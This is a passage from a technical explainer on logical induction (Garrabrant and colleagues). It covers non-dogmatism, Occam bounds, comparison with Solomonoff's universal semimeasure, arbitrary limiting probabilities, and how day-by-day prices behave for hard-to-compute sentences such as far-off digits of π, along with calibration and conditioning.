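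The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys at most k+1 shares in total, of any sentences on the list, and only at prices below 1/(k+1) dollars, so it risks at most $1. If there were no such ε, some sentence on the list would eventually become cheap enough for trader k to finish buying its k+1 shares. Because the list is consistent, some plausible world makes all the purchased sentences true. In that world, the shares are worth k+1 dollars and trader k is at least k dollars ahead.

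None of these traders exploits the market alone, because each one stops buying. But a single trader can combine the orders of traders 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on (the numbers j × 2^j), multiplied by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The combined losses are at most $1. Trader 24 can gain $24, so its scaled orders can gain $3, and those of trader 64 can gain $4. The combined trader's possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

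### The Occam bounds

These theorems don't establish how small a positive limit can be. The Occam bounds give a lower bound that depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs the sentence.

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. For a fixed universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, the prefix complexity κ(φ) of a sentence φ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output φ and stop without reading further. No such program is the beginning of another, so the sum of 2^(−κ(φ)) over all sentences is at most 1.

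Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor has a positive constant C such that, for every sentence φ:

- P∞(φ) ≥ C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not refute φ.
- P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory does not prove φ.

For example, if the shortest program for an independent sentence has 20 bits, the sentence's limiting probability is at least C/1,048,576. Adding ten bits makes this lower bound about a thousand times smaller.

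Another series of traders enforces the first bound. Trader k buys up to k+1 shares of each sentence φ, at prices below 2^(−κ(φ))/(k+1) dollars. It therefore spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ and at most $1 on all sentences together. If no constant C worked, every trader in the series would buy k+1 shares of some sentence that the theory never refutes, and a combined trader would again exploit the market. No program can compute κ(φ), but a trader can run more and more programs and use the length of the shortest one found so far that outputs φ. That length is never less than κ(φ), so the trader's price limit is never too high and it stays within its budget.

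The theorem gives no value for C, which depends on the logical inductor and the universal machine. The bounds therefore give no number for any particular sentence and are more useful for comparing large families of sentences. Suppose we add the names c₁, c₂, c₃, … to the language, with no axioms about what they stand for. A short program can print the claim that the first million of them are the first million digits of π. The claim that they are a particular million digits with no pattern needs a program of about 3.3 million bits, so its lower bound is much smaller.

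For a list of sentences that a program can produce, uniform non-dogmatism can give a much stronger bound than the Occam bound. A program that prints the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC has to specify n, which generally takes more bits as n grows. The Occam bound for these conjunctions therefore falls towards 0, while their limiting probabilities all stay above the same ε.

### Predicting observed data

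Sentences about data, such as a series of coin tosses, are also independent if no axiom mentions the data. Solomonoff's theory, the standard for predicting data without knowing its source, uses a function called the universal semimeasure.

Suppose a universal machine reads random coin tosses as its program and prints bits as it runs. For any finite string of bits σ, let M(σ) be the probability that the output begins with σ. Then M(σ0) + M(σ1) ≤ M(σ), where σ0 and σ1 are σ with one more bit. With ordinary probabilities the two sides would be equal, but here the machine may print σ and then nothing more. A function with this property, whose value for the empty string is at most 1, is a semimeasure. M is universal because it dominates every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, which means that M is at least some positive constant times that semimeasure. For example, if a 100-bit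 program prints an endless sequence, M gives every opening part of that sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100).

To compare a logical inductor with M, we can let each basic statement bₙ from the coin-toss example now stand for "the nth observed bit is 1". Let P∞(σ) be the limiting probability that the observations begin with the string σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P∞ dominates M, which means there is a positive constant C such that P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ) for every σ.

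If this failed, some strings would be priced far below the weight M assigns them. Trader k could spend $1 on such strings and get an average payout, weighted by M, of at least k+1 dollars. On some sequence of observations, the payout must be at least that average. Since no axiom restricts the observations, a world with that sequence always remains plausible, and a trader combining these traders would exploit the market.

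On the logarithmic scale used for the prediction market of Kelly bettors, the total error of P∞ exceeds that of M by at most ln(1/C). If C were 1/1,000, the excess would be at most about 6.9, no matter how much data there was. The total error of M has a similar bound relative to every computable method of prediction. So a reasoner who had the limiting probabilities would learn any pattern in the data that a program could predict.

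M does not dominate P∞ in return. To see why, number all programs, and call an infinite sequence of bits a guide if its nth bit equals the output of the nth program whenever that program stops with output 0 or 1. The other bits can be anything. No program can produce a guide. If one could, we could write a program Q that looks up its own bit in the guide and outputs the opposite, so the guide's bit for Q would differ from Q's output, contradicting the definition of a guide.

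P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all guides. We can run all programs side by side, adding bₙ to a list when the nth program outputs 1 and "not bₙ" when it outputs 0. This list is consistent and a program can generate it, so uniform non-dogmatism applies to its growing conjunctions.

M gives the same set probability 0. Otherwise, we could choose finitely many opening strings such that guides had at least five-sixths of M's total probability on their continuations. For each program, we could then approximate M on these continuations and write down the more probable bit. Whenever the program output 0 or 1, the guides would all have the same bit, and their share of the probability would make it the more probable one. This procedure would therefore produce a guide, which is impossible.

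This advantage over M probably matters little for physical observations. M dominates the distribution of any data source that a program can simulate, including one that tosses coins. Such a source therefore produces a guide with probability 0. If physical observations come from such a source, then with probability 1 P∞ can outperform M by only a limited total amount.

The advantage matters more for arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if we match mathematical sentences with bits and condition M on PA's axioms one at a time, M's probability for the growing conjunction of axioms goes to 0. The conditional probabilities are then ratios of two numbers that approach 0, and they may behave badly. P∞'s probability for the conjunction stays above a fixed positive number.

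### Making the limit any chosen value

Non-dogmatism allows the limiting probability of "PA is consistent" to be 0.999 or 0.001. *Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence*, an Alignment Forum post listed in a MIRI newsletter (MIRI, 2016), shows that both are possible.

The proof uses universal inductors, a variant of logical inductors that Garrabrant (2016) defined in *Universal Inductors*. A universal inductor starts with no axioms and has a full probability distribution over infinite bit sequences each day, so its probabilities obey the addition rule from the start. If each bit represents the truth value of a basic statement, conditioning on the theorems listed so far turns the universal inductor into a logical inductor for PA, ZFC or any other theory. The result also holds for ordinary logical inductors.

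Suppose we divide a theory's completions into finitely many groups, each consisting of the completions that make a certain sentence true. Suppose we also give each group a positive rational weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Then some logical inductor has exactly these weights as its limiting probabilities for the groups.

Suppose φ is independent and we want its limiting probability to be 0.9. We add one trader to TradingFirm's orders before passing them to MarketMaker. Each day, when the price of φ is p, this trader buys 0.9 − p shares, or sells p − 0.9 shares if p is above 0.9. At a price of 70 cents it buys 0.2 shares, which gains 6 cents if φ is true and loses 14 cents if φ is false. If we weight these outcomes by 0.9 and 0.1, the average gain is 5.4 − 1.4 = 4 cents. In general, the average gain is (0.9 − p)² dollars, which is never negative.

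The rest of the argument compares this average with the limits on everyone's winnings:

1. MarketMaker keeps the total gain of all traders below $1 in every world, and TradingFirm can lose at most $2 in plausible worlds. So the new trader is never more than $3 ahead in any plausible world.
2. The new trader's average net worth, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, is never negative. If it is at most $3 ahead where φ is true, it can be at most $27 behind where φ is false.
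3. TradingFirm's gain is therefore at most $28 in any plausible world. An efficient trader that exploited the market would make TradingFirm's gain unlimited, so the market is still a logical inductor.
4. If the price of φ settled at 80 cents, the new trader's average gain would approach one cent a day and eventually pass $3. But it is never more than $3 ahead whether φ is true or false. The same argument rules out every limit except 0.9.

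The new trader can lose far more than TradingFirm's $2, which lets it keep control of the price. For a limit of 0.999, its possible loss rises to $2,997. For a limit of exactly 1, the loss would be unbounded, which fits with non-dogmatism. The argument also needs φ to be independent. Otherwise, one of the two kinds of world would stop being plausible, and the limits in steps 1 and 2 would no longer apply to both. This was apparently the first logical inductor for which anyone knew the limiting probability of a particular independent sentence.

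Allowing traders exponential time instead of polynomial time does not rule out any limiting probabilities. *Logical Inductors Contain Logical Inductors Over Other Complexity Classes* proves that if we keep an ordinary logical inductor's prices only from selected days that get rapidly further apart, those prices form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders cannot exploit. The selected prices approach the same limits as the full sequence.

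We also can't remove the arbitrariness by averaging two logical inductors, because the average may not be a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample in which one of the two resists more powerful traders than the other. Suppose the weaker one prices every sentence in a hard series at 50 cents on the day it comes up, while the stronger one prices the true ones near $1 and the false ones near zero. The average price is then about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. An efficient trader who couldn't work out the answers could buy the sentences priced near 75 cents and sell those priced near 25 cents, gaining about 25 cents each time.

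### Finite lists and infinite sets

On any finite list of sentences, the only restrictions common to the limits of all logical inductors are coherence and non-dogmatism. For example, ten sentences divide the completions of the theory into at most 1,024 groups, according to which of the ten are true. The groups can have any positive rational weights that add up to 1.

It follows that for any probability measure on completions, any finite list of sentences, and any margin of error, some logical inductor has limits that match the measure on those sentences to within that margin. In other words, the set of limits is dense in the weak topology. For example, a measure can assign probability 1 to "PA is inconsistent", so some logical inductor gives that sentence a limit of 0.999.

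This is no longer true if we compare measures on all sets of completions at once, including sets that no finite list of sentences describes. The total variation distance between two measures is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of completions. It ranges from 0, for identical measures, to 1.

One completion of PA contains exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Every logical inductor for PA gives this completion probability 0, so the inductor's distance from the measure that puts all its probability on this completion is 1.

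To see why, suppose a logical inductor gave the completion of all truths a probability of 0.01. As we accept more true sentences, we rule out more of the other completions, and the total probability of those that remain falls towards 0.01. After finitely many sentences it is below 0.02, so the completion of all truths has more than half of it. Let α be the conjunction of the sentences accepted so far. Conditional on α, every true sentence has a probability above 1/2 and every false one has a probability below 1/2. A program could therefore use each day's prices to guess whether any given sentence was true, and its guesses would eventually be right and stay right. But no program can do this for all arithmetical sentences, by the earlier argument from Tarski's theorem.

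Logical inductors can match the truth on any finite list of sentences to within any margin, but they give probability 0 to the complete set of true sentences. Similarly, for any infinite sequence of bits, some program prints the first million bits correctly, but for many sequences, no program prints the whole sequence.

*Universal Inductors* also asks how far the limits of different universal inductors must agree on infinite sets, and specifically whether any two of these limits always dominate each other. If they do, the total prediction errors of the two limits differ by at most a fixed amount on any data. The two limits could still give very different probabilities to an individual sentence.

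### What a limit of 0.7 can mean

If the limit of "PA is consistent" is 0.7, one could read 0.7 as a degree of belief in a fact about the ordinary numbers. Either some ordinary number codes a proof of a contradiction or none does, whatever PA can prove. If a Π₁ sentence such as this one is false, it has an ordinary counterexample, so PA refutes it and its limit is 0. A Π₁ sentence is therefore true exactly when its limit is positive, and someone who knew all the limits would know which Π₁ sentences are true.

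The limiting probability of a sentence gives information about its truth only through whether it is zero. Limits of 0.7 and 0.01 both show that "PA is consistent" is true, and the trader added to TradingFirm can change one limit into the other without changing any fact about the ordinary numbers. For a Π₂ sentence, a positive limit doesn't establish truth, because a false Π₂ sentence can be independent. The size of the limit therefore can't measure how strongly the facts about the ordinary numbers support the sentence.

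The number could instead be a weighting of completions. Gaifman's theorem supports this reading, since it makes 0.7 the probability of the set of completions in which the sentence is true. This reading seems especially natural for a question such as the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets and is independent of ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Some set theorists doubt that this question has a definite answer. The weights also determine how the reasoner should respond to a new axiom. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a new axiom consistent with the theory gives a logical inductor for the extended theory.

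This interpretation does not explain why the completions should have these weights. Demski's probabilities come from a random process, so 0.7 would mean that the process keeps the sentence in about 70% of its runs, but a logical inductor's probabilities do not come from such a process.

The weights also cannot describe ways the ordinary numbers might really be. The completion of all arithmetical truths has probability 0, and every other completion of PA contains a false statement about the ordinary numbers, so only structures with nonstandard numbers satisfy it. In defense of the weights, a reasoner with finitely many proofs can never single out the true completion, and weights on the others can still give good answers about any finite list of sentences, but these facts don't determine which weights to use.

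The remaining possibility is that the number is an artefact of how the algorithm lists and funds its traders. TradingFirm gives more weight to traders that come earlier in its list, and the order of the list is arbitrary. The order doesn't affect the limit for a theorem, because traders who bet against the theorem eventually lose their budgets. But no proof ever settles an independent sentence, so the order can affect its limit. Solomonoff's theory has a similar arbitrary element in the choice of universal machine, but enough data eventually outweigh that choice, whereas PA never provides the corresponding data about its own consistency.

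This account explains the size of the number better than the other two, but not every feature of the limits is arbitrary, because coherence and uniform non-dogmatism hold whatever the order of the list of traders. The limits are best understood as prior weights on completions of the theory. Logic determines how the weights of related sentences fit together, but the value 0.7 mostly reflects which traders the builder put first and how much money they had.

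## Statements the theory can settle: probabilities before the proof

The limiting probability of a decidable sentence is always exactly 0 or 1, while that of an independent sentence can be 0.7 or almost any other value. "The 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" therefore has the same limit in every logical inductor for PA, and also in the simple program that prices each sentence at 0 until it finds a proof. A reasoner who wants a sensible probability, such as 1/10, before finishing the calculation has to use the prices on particular days.

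Those prices can be anything on any given day, because a logical inductor remains one even if its prices are changed arbitrarily on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove results about infinite sequences of similar sentences. They take the price of the first sentence on day 1, the price of the second on day 2, and so on, and work out what these prices approach.

### Digits that nobody can calculate

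The main example uses the Ackermann function, which soon outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. In the usual version, Ack(0, n) is n+1, and Ack(m+1, n) is the result of starting from 1 and applying the function Ack(m, ·) n+1 times. Then Ack(1, n) is n+2, Ack(2, n) is 2n+3, and Ack(3, n) is 2^(n+3) − 3. So Ack(1,1) = 3, Ack(2,2) = 7 and Ack(3,3) = 61, but Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

Let φ_n be the sentence "the Ack(n,n)-th decimal digit of π is 7". φ_1, φ_2 and φ_3 are false, because the 3rd, 7th and 61st decimal digits of π are 1, 6 and 5. PA decides φ_4, because the calculation is finite, but no physical computer could carry it out. A program can still write down φ_n quickly, because the sentence includes the definition of Ack instead of the value of Ack(n,n).

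If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. But for each fixed n, the price of φ_n approaches $0 or $1 as the days pass. The following invented prices show how both can be true:

| Sentence | Day 4 | Day 1,000 | Day 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_4 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0 |
| φ_1,000 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1 |
| φ_1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

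The prices on the diagonal are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.10, and they approach 0.1. The last column contains only 0s and 1s. If one in ten of these digits is a 7, the column never converges as n grows.

Taking the limits in the other order gives a third answer. On any single day, the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives only finitely many sentences a price above zero, so each day's column is all zeros from some point on and its limit is 0. We therefore get no limit if we take the limit over days first, 0 if we take the limit over sentences first, and 0.1 if both advance together.

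The prices therefore approach their limits at different speeds for different sentences. For every large n, the day-n price of φ_n is about 0.1 away from its limit if φ_n is false and about 0.9 away if it is true, so however long the reasoner runs, some prices are still far from their limits.

### Theorems that are easy to list and hard to prove

The simplest result of this kind, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, concerns efficient series of sentences. A series φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is efficient if a program can write its nth sentence in polynomial time. For such a series, P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 if PA proves every sentence and 0 if PA refutes every sentence, however long the proofs are.

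Suppose the price of φ_n on day n kept falling below 80 cents. A trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process proves the sentence, and then repeat. The trader never has more than 80 cents at stake and gains at least 20 cents each time, so it exploits the market.

This trader has to detect when a proof has arrived, but the deductive process may be too slow for an efficient trader to run up to the present day. In the full proof, the trader therefore reruns the process from the beginning each day for at most a set number of steps, which grows with n, and treats a share as unsettled until this check reaches the proof. The trader eventually detects the proof, and the delay does no other harm.

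For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can't prove this in general. For each n, PA still proves "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n", because the program's run on that input can be written out as a proof. By provability induction, the probability assigned to the nth sentence on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the run takes far longer than n days. The general claim, "on every input, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", has a limiting probability below 1, as does the consistency of PA.

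Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy checking the conjectures of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often had no proofs. In their telling, once Hardy has verified enough of them, he starts to trust new ones that he is far from being able to prove.

Checking the nth sentence on day n is only a convention. The sentences φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, φ_16 and so on also form an efficient series of theorems, so the price of sentence number n² on day n approaches $1. The confidence also lasts, because the lowest price of φ_n on day n or any later day approaches $1 as n grows.

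Provability induction doesn't apply to sentences about the digits of π, because some are theorems, others are refutable, and by assumption no efficient program can separate the two.

### Prices that will change later

A second theorem, preemptive learning, connects the price of φ_n on day n with its prices on later days:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (the highest price of φ_n on day n or later).

Here "lim inf" means the highest level that the values fall below by any given margin only finitely often. So if every late sentence in the series reaches 10 cents at some point after its day, its price on the day itself eventually stays above any level below 10 cents, such as 9.9 cents. A matching equation holds for upper limits and the lowest later prices.

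If the equation failed, a trader could buy φ_n on day n at, say, 6 cents and sell it later at 9 cents, making a profit whether or not φ_n is true.

However, the price may take a long time to rise. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a trader that buys something for $1 every day and sells the purchase from day n for $2 on day 4n. By day 100 it has spent $100 and sold only its first 25 purchases, for $50, so it is $50 behind. By day 1,000 it is $500 behind. Every purchase eventually makes a profit, but the trader's possible losses have no limit, so it doesn't exploit the market.

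They solve this by scaling down each new purchase so that the purchases still waiting for a profit never total more than one share. As old purchases pay off, the trader can make new ones. If worthwhile opportunities keep coming, its profits still grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this as a general lemma about guaranteed returns on investment and use it to prove many of their other theorems.

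For the digits of π, suppose the price of each φ_n will stay at about 10 cents for a long time before the calculation finishes. If φ_n is false, its highest later price may be no more than 10 cents, and if φ_n is true, its lowest later price may be no less. The two equations together then imply that the price on day n is also about 10 cents. This doesn't explain why the price would be 10 cents rather than 30.

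### Why one digit in ten gives a price of ten cents

The explanation depends on what it means for digits to be unpredictable. A gambler looking for a pattern might pick out the sentences for even n, or those priced below 6 cents, and hope that more than a tenth of them are true. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if every such attempt fails, meaning that for every efficient rule that selects infinitely many sentences, the proportion of true ones among those selected so far approaches p. The rule may use the market's prices, as long as it depends on them continuously, and may give a sentence partial weight, such as one half.

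"Logical Induction" proves that if an efficient series is pseudorandom with frequency p, then P_n(φ_n) approaches p. Suppose that p is 0.1 and the price keeps falling to 6 cents or less. A trader that buys a share each time is following an efficient selection rule, so about one in ten of its shares will pay out $1. A thousand shares cost at most $60 and pay about $100. If the price instead kept rising to 15 cents or more, a trader could sell a thousand shares for at least $150 and owe about $100. Either way, the trader limits its risk by keeping no more than one share unsettled at a time.

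The result for π is conditional on the digits in question being pseudorandom in this sense, which Garrabrant and colleagues assume but don't prove. This assumption is slightly stronger than it looks, because the selection rules can depend on the prices of a logical inductor for PA, which uses more computation than any efficient trader. The digits have to be unpredictable even given those prices.

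The frequency may also change from day to day. Suppose someone found a fast method to determine whether digit number Ack(n,n) was odd, and nothing else about the digits was predictable. Since 7 is odd, the price of φ_n would approach 20 cents on days when the digit was odd and zero on days when it was even. The average price might still be 10 cents, but a reasoner who kept the price at 10 cents every day would lose money to anyone who knew the method.

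### Probabilities that add up before the answer is known

The program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 also shows how sentences constrain one another. Provability induction makes the reasoner confident that the output on input n is one of the three, but doesn't determine the individual prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2", which might depend on many clues. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, whatever these prices are, their sum on day n approaches $1, even if the program won't finish running on input n for a very long time.

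Suppose the prices are 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. When the program finishes, exactly one share pays out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents without having to predict the output. If the prices added up to 80 cents, the trader would buy one share of each.

The general theorem, affine coherence, covers any linear relationship that a program can write down efficiently. In one of the paper's examples, exactly three of every seven sentences are true, but it's hard to tell which. The sum of the seven prices then approaches $3. In another, the main program outputs 0 on input n whenever a helper program reports an error on n. The price of "the main program outputs 0 on input n" is then at least the price of "the helper reports an error on input n", minus a difference that shrinks to zero as n grows.

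The proof has two stages. First, a relationship that holds in every completion also holds between the limiting probabilities, because these are weighted averages over completions. Second, if the relationship holds between the limiting probabilities of the nth sentences for all large n, the day-n prices come to satisfy it too. Otherwise, a trader could buy the underpriced combination and sell it when its price rose to the limiting value.

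Finite additivity holds approximately on day n, not only in the limit. If PA proves for each n that φ_n and ψ_n are mutually exclusive, the gap between P_n(φ_n or ψ_n) and P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) shrinks to zero as n grows, whether or not PA can decide the sentences. For example, the sum of the day-n prices for the ten possible values of the Ack(n,n)-th digit of π approaches $1.

Prices that satisfy a relationship can still be wrong individually. For example, the three prices for the program's output might be 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when the output is 2. The theorem requires the total size of the coefficients to stay bounded, so it covers ten alternatives for every digit but doesn't guarantee that the prices of n alternatives on day n add up to $1.

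### Inductive coherence

Before logical induction, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, had proposed a weaker condition on day-n probabilities. It has three parts:

1. The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence in an efficient series provably implies the next, P_n(φ_n) converges.
3. If exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true for each n, provably, and all three series are efficient, then the sum of their day-n probabilities approaches 1.

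These conditions imply that the day-n probabilities of an efficient series of theorems approach 1, as one can see by taking a contradiction as both the second and third sentences in part 3. They also imply limits for single sentences, because repeating the same sentence every day counts as an efficient series, and these limits are then coherent.

The conditions also apply to series of mutually exclusive sentences, such as "the first head came on toss n". Let ψ_n be "there was a head by toss n". Each ψ_n implies the next, so by part 2 the day-n probabilities of ψ_n and ψ_(n−1) approach the same number p. Either there was a head before toss n (ψ_(n−1)), the first head came on toss n, or there was no head by toss n (not ψ_n), and exactly one of these is true. The probabilities of the first and third approach p and 1 − p, so the probability of the second must approach 0.

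One algorithm that meets the condition, a variation on Demski's method, samples random programs that print lists of sentences. On day n it samples 2^n programs and runs each for 2^n steps. It adds a program's sentences to its collection unless a proof of at most 2^n symbols, or a slightly more elaborate check, shows that they conflict with the sentences already there. The probability of φ is the chance that φ ends up in the collection.

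*Inductive Coherence* points out that there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent algorithm to assign a probability of 10% to the 10^100th digit of π being a 7. The condition's three parts make the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1, but don't make them equal. A separate algorithm could learn such frequencies, and the paper leaves open how to combine the two approaches. Logical induction does both, since Garrabrant and colleagues show that every logical inductor is inductively coherent, and the theorem about pseudorandom series gives the 10% probability.

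### Calibration and clusters of truths

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. A logical inductor may not look well calibrated, since Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a sensible reasoner will often look badly calibrated.

Suppose sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster says that digit number Ack(k,k) of π is even, so the sentences in a cluster are all true or all false. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should assign each sentence a probability of 50%. If the cluster of 10,000 is true, at least 10,000 of the first 11,111 sentences are true, or about 90%. If the cluster of 100,000 is then false, at most 11,111 of the first 111,111 are true, or about 10%. The proportion keeps swinging because each cluster, when it ends, makes up about 90% of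 all the sentences so far. The proportion is close to the reasoner's 50% only around the times it passes that value.

The calibration theorem applies to the decidable sentences in an efficient series whose day-n price is about 80 cents, assuming there are infinitely many. If the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often, but it can be far from 80% in between.

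If the parities of the digits are unpredictable, the price of the nth sentence in the clusters still approaches the right value, 50 cents. To get this result, Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the definition of pseudorandomness to consider only patient selections, which leave time for earlier sentences to be settled before giving much weight to later ones. Such a selection puts only limited weight on any one cluster, so a long run of identical answers counts roughly as a single answer. A trader that bought one share per cluster at 40 cents would win about half the time and gain ten cents a share on average.

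Calibration is also easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster has given 80% to 100 claims and only 70 were true. If she now gives 80% to 50 claims that she knows are true, 120 of her 150 claims will be true, which is exactly 80%. A stronger theorem therefore covers the bias on any selection of sentences that an efficient rule can make. The bias is the average difference between a sentence's price and its truth value, counting true as 1 and false as 0. On every such selection, it either converges to zero or keeps returning close to zero. A rule that could pick out the forecaster's 50 easy claims would reveal that her probabilities for them were 20 percentage points too low.

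The exception for swings disappears if the reasoner gets enough feedback. If the selected sentences are spaced far enough apart that a program can work out the truth of each one in time for the next, the bias converges to zero. With the clusters, this would mean predicting one sentence and then skipping ahead until the program had calculated its digit.

### How long it takes

None of these theorems gives a day by which the prices will be good. When Garrabrant and colleagues say that a logical inductor assigns the right probabilities in a timely manner, they mean that for any margin of error, there is some day N after which the nth sentence's price on day n is always within that margin. No limit on N could hold for all logical inductors, because the prices up to any given day can be nonsense.

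For the paper's particular algorithm, the cap on each trader's winnings does provide a weak limit. Suppose the trader that buys theorems below 80 cents has the same $6,144 cap as the trader that profited from price swings. At a profit of 20 cents each, it can complete at most 30,720 purchases. But while it waits for a proof, it buys nothing, so it can't profit from the prices of other theorems, however wrong they are. If the proof of φ_n arrives on day 10^(n−1), a trader that buys φ_3 on day 3 has to wait until day 100. If it then buys φ_100, it has to wait until day 10^99. To earn 60 cents from three such purchases, it has to wait until a day whose number has about 10^99 digits.

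The wrong prices could also begin after a trillion days of good ones, and the cap would limit only how many times the trader could profit from them. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated trader could exploit wrong prices sooner, but they don't calculate how much sooner.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove these results and report no experiments. They say logical inductors are not intended for practical use, but point out that many practical methods share Solomonoff's basic approach of combining the predictions of several models. They hope logical induction will lead to practical methods too.

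An experiment with the digits of π would need a function that grows more slowly than Ackermann's, such as 2^n, because with Ackermann's nobody could ever check the price of φ_4. The experiment could show how quickly one particular program's prices approached 10 cents, which the theorems don't specify. But it could not contradict the theorems, since they are compatible with any prices over a finite number of days.

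## How the probabilities change, and why the limit cannot be held from the start

A logical inductor may revise any price on any day. In classical probability, you revise beliefs only by conditioning on what you have observed. You can also condition a logical inductor's prices, which is how to add an axiom to its theory, but its daily revisions follow a looser rule.

### Conditional prices

In ordinary probability, the probability of φ given ψ is P(φ and ψ) divided by P(ψ). Suppose the limiting probabilities of "PA is consistent" and "ZFC is consistent" are 0.7 and 0.42. If ZFC is consistent then so is PA, so the limiting probability that both are consistent is also 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.7 gives a limiting probability of 0.6 that ZFC is consistent given that PA is.

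Garrabrant and colleagues use the same ratio for the prices on a single day, but cap it at 1. They need the cap because "φ and ψ" may cost more than ψ until the prices reflect that the first implies the second. In their example of day 17, "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, so the conditional probability would be 1,200% without the cap. They also set the conditional price to 1 whenever ψ has a price of 0, to avoid dividing by zero.

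For a fixed pair of sentences φ and ψ, the cap makes no difference in the limit if the theory does not refute ψ. The limiting probability of ψ is then positive and at least as high as the limiting probability of "φ and ψ", so the daily ratio converges to an ordinary conditional probability.

### Adding an axiom by conditioning

If you have a logical inductor for PA and want to add the axiom "PA is consistent", you can condition its probabilities on the new axiom instead of building a new inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these conditional probabilities form a logical inductor for the enlarged theory, a result they call closure under conditioning. The conditional probabilities therefore converge to coherent limits and have all the other properties that follow from the logical induction criterion.

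The proof uses bets that are void if the new axiom is false. Let ψ be the axiom, and suppose some efficient trader could exploit the conditional prices. A second trader can copy its trades in the original market. If ψ costs 50 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents, the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. Whenever the first trader buys a share of φ at 40 cents, the copycat buys a share of "φ and ψ" for 20 cents and sells 0.4 shares of ψ, also for 20 cents. The two traders then have these gains:

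| World | First trader | Copycat |
|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| ψ true, φ false | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |
| ψ false | not plausible in the enlarged theory | $0 |

The copycat does exactly as well as the first trader wherever ψ is true, and it neither gains nor loses anywhere else. So it exploits the original market, which is impossible if that market is a logical inductor.

Two details need repair. First, the number of shares of ψ that the copycat sells is a ratio with ψ's price in the denominator, so it could be very large if ψ's price were near zero. But the theory doesn't refute ψ, so by non-dogmatism its price falls below some positive level on only finitely many days, and changing the prices on those days doesn't affect whether the market is a logical inductor. Second, when "φ and ψ" costs more than ψ, the conditional price of φ is capped at $1, and nobody can gain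 by buying at $1. The copycat therefore skips these purchases, but it has to phase them out gradually to stay continuous. The phase-out costs it at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, and at most $1 in total.

The theorem also covers an efficiently computable sequence of axioms that are jointly consistent with the theory. On day n, you condition on the first n axioms. In a world where the first nine axioms are true and the tenth is false, the copycat's bets from the first nine days count in full. Its losses there are bounded, because that world was still plausible for the first trader on those days. From day 10 on, the copycat's bets are void in that world.

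### Conditioning on a refuted sentence

If the theory refutes ψ, the limiting probabilities of ψ and "φ and ψ" are both 0, so their ratio is undefined. The theorem then holds only vacuously. Adding ψ makes the theory inconsistent, so from some day on no world is plausible. No trader can then make unlimited gains in plausible worlds, so any prices satisfy the criterion.

The ratio on a particular day isn't reliable either. Once the deductive process has refuted ψ, a trader can sell 2^n shares of it on day n without risk. The prices of ψ and "φ and ψ" must then shrink faster than 2^(−n), or a trader could exploit the market. The conditional price is therefore a ratio of two tiny numbers, and no known theorem guarantees that it is sensible. If the price of ψ reaches exactly 0, the convention gives every sentence a conditional price of 1, including "0=1".

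Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from false statements. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a mathematician asked in 1993 what would be true if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. The mathematician would have mentioned elliptic curves that are not "modular", because any counterexample to the theorem would produce one. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic has allowed any answer, such as 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues think a logical inductor's conditional prices are probably reasonable while a proof is a long way off, because its prices then have to allow for the theorem being false, but they have no guarantee of this.

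The gap matters for a program that chooses among three actions by predicting what would happen if it took each one. If the program is deterministic, it will take only one of them, and a long enough calculation will show that it does not take the other two. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who argue that questions of this kind are central to designing robust decision-making algorithms.

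### Why the daily changes are not Bayesian updates

A Bayesian reasoner has one prior, and its beliefs at any later time are that prior conditioned on everything it has observed. A logical inductor's observations are theorems, but its prices today are not yesterday's prices conditioned on today's theorems. In the earlier example with three traders, the price of φ fell from $1 to 70 cents when one trader's budget ran out, although the deductive process had listed nothing about φ. Prices can also change because new traders join every day and the existing ones have more time to compute.

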